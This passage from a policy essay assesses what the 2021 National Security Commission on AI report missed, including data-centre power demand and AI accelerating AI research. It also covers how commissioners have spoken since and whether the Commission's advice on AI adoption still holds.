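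The best evidence available in 2021 was also reassuring, which probably makes this the easiest of the five omissions to excuse. In a February 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres had used only 6 percent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing had risen by 550 percent. More efficient equipment had offset nearly all the growth, but this stopped once companies began filling buildings with AI chips. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and might use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

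**AI that speeds up AI research.** This is the hardest to excuse, because the idea was more than 50 years old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". There were practical examples too. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to design others, some of which matched or beat the best human-designed networks.

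The commissioners were enthusiastic about AI that sped up research in other fields. In the draft they listed new materials, drugs and vaccines among the likely results, but not better AI. This omission matters for their other forecasts, because someone who expects people to do all the AI research will also expect progress to continue at roughly the speed people can manage. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

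### What commissioners and staff have said since

No commissioner or senior staff member appears to have published an account of what the 2021 report missed. Schmidt has come closest, though he has mostly discussed China. At Harvard in October 2023, he said the United States was ahead in AI. A year later at the same forum, he said it was falling behind, partly because China had more electricity for training models, Mao and Patel (2024) reported. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, and that he was "now wrong."

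In 2021 Schmidt expected China to catch up quickly with the United States. He later became more confident in the American lead, then corrected that view. His original forecast was closer to the truth than the one that replaced it. The gap is hard to measure, and his opinion of it seems to have changed with each impressive new model.

In a statement to one of the Senate's AI forums, Schmidt said he had come to discuss the latest developments, "notably, large language models", and their effect on national security. In 2021, he and his colleagues on the Commission had treated such models as one application among many. He presented the change in emphasis as news about the technology, not as a correction to the report.

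Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, called its report "the country's first national security document focused on technology strategy", according to AI Today, his own organisation's promotional magazine. He also told senators that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the Commission (Bajraktari). He did not assess the forecasts in either statement. Leaders of a successor organisation have little reason to publicise the original's mistakes, although admitting a few might make their new forecasts more believable.

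### The case that the adoption agenda was right

The commissioners' best defence is that better forecasts would not have changed much of their advice. Even if they had foreseen ChatGPT in 2020, agencies would still have needed faster approvals, usable data and people who could test it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. Yet some officials told GAO that they had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals, a complaint the commissioners had made in 2021. Agencies also did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI.

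Two officials' accounts also suggest that the tools are worth adopting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could cut the work of drafting a report to Congress from 200 hours to five (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Another official said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both men were promoting the programme, and neither published a comparison that outsiders could check. Congress, which ordered the reports, is well placed to judge whether they have improved.

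This defence works better for the Commission's advice on institutions than for its ranking of priorities. If the commissioners had expected a few companies to build general-purpose models, they would have had good reason to ask sooner for a government testing centre with its own computing power and for laboratories secure against foreign spies. They could have asked for both without predicting when AGI would arrive, and both would have needed the technical staff that the Commission was already trying to recruit.
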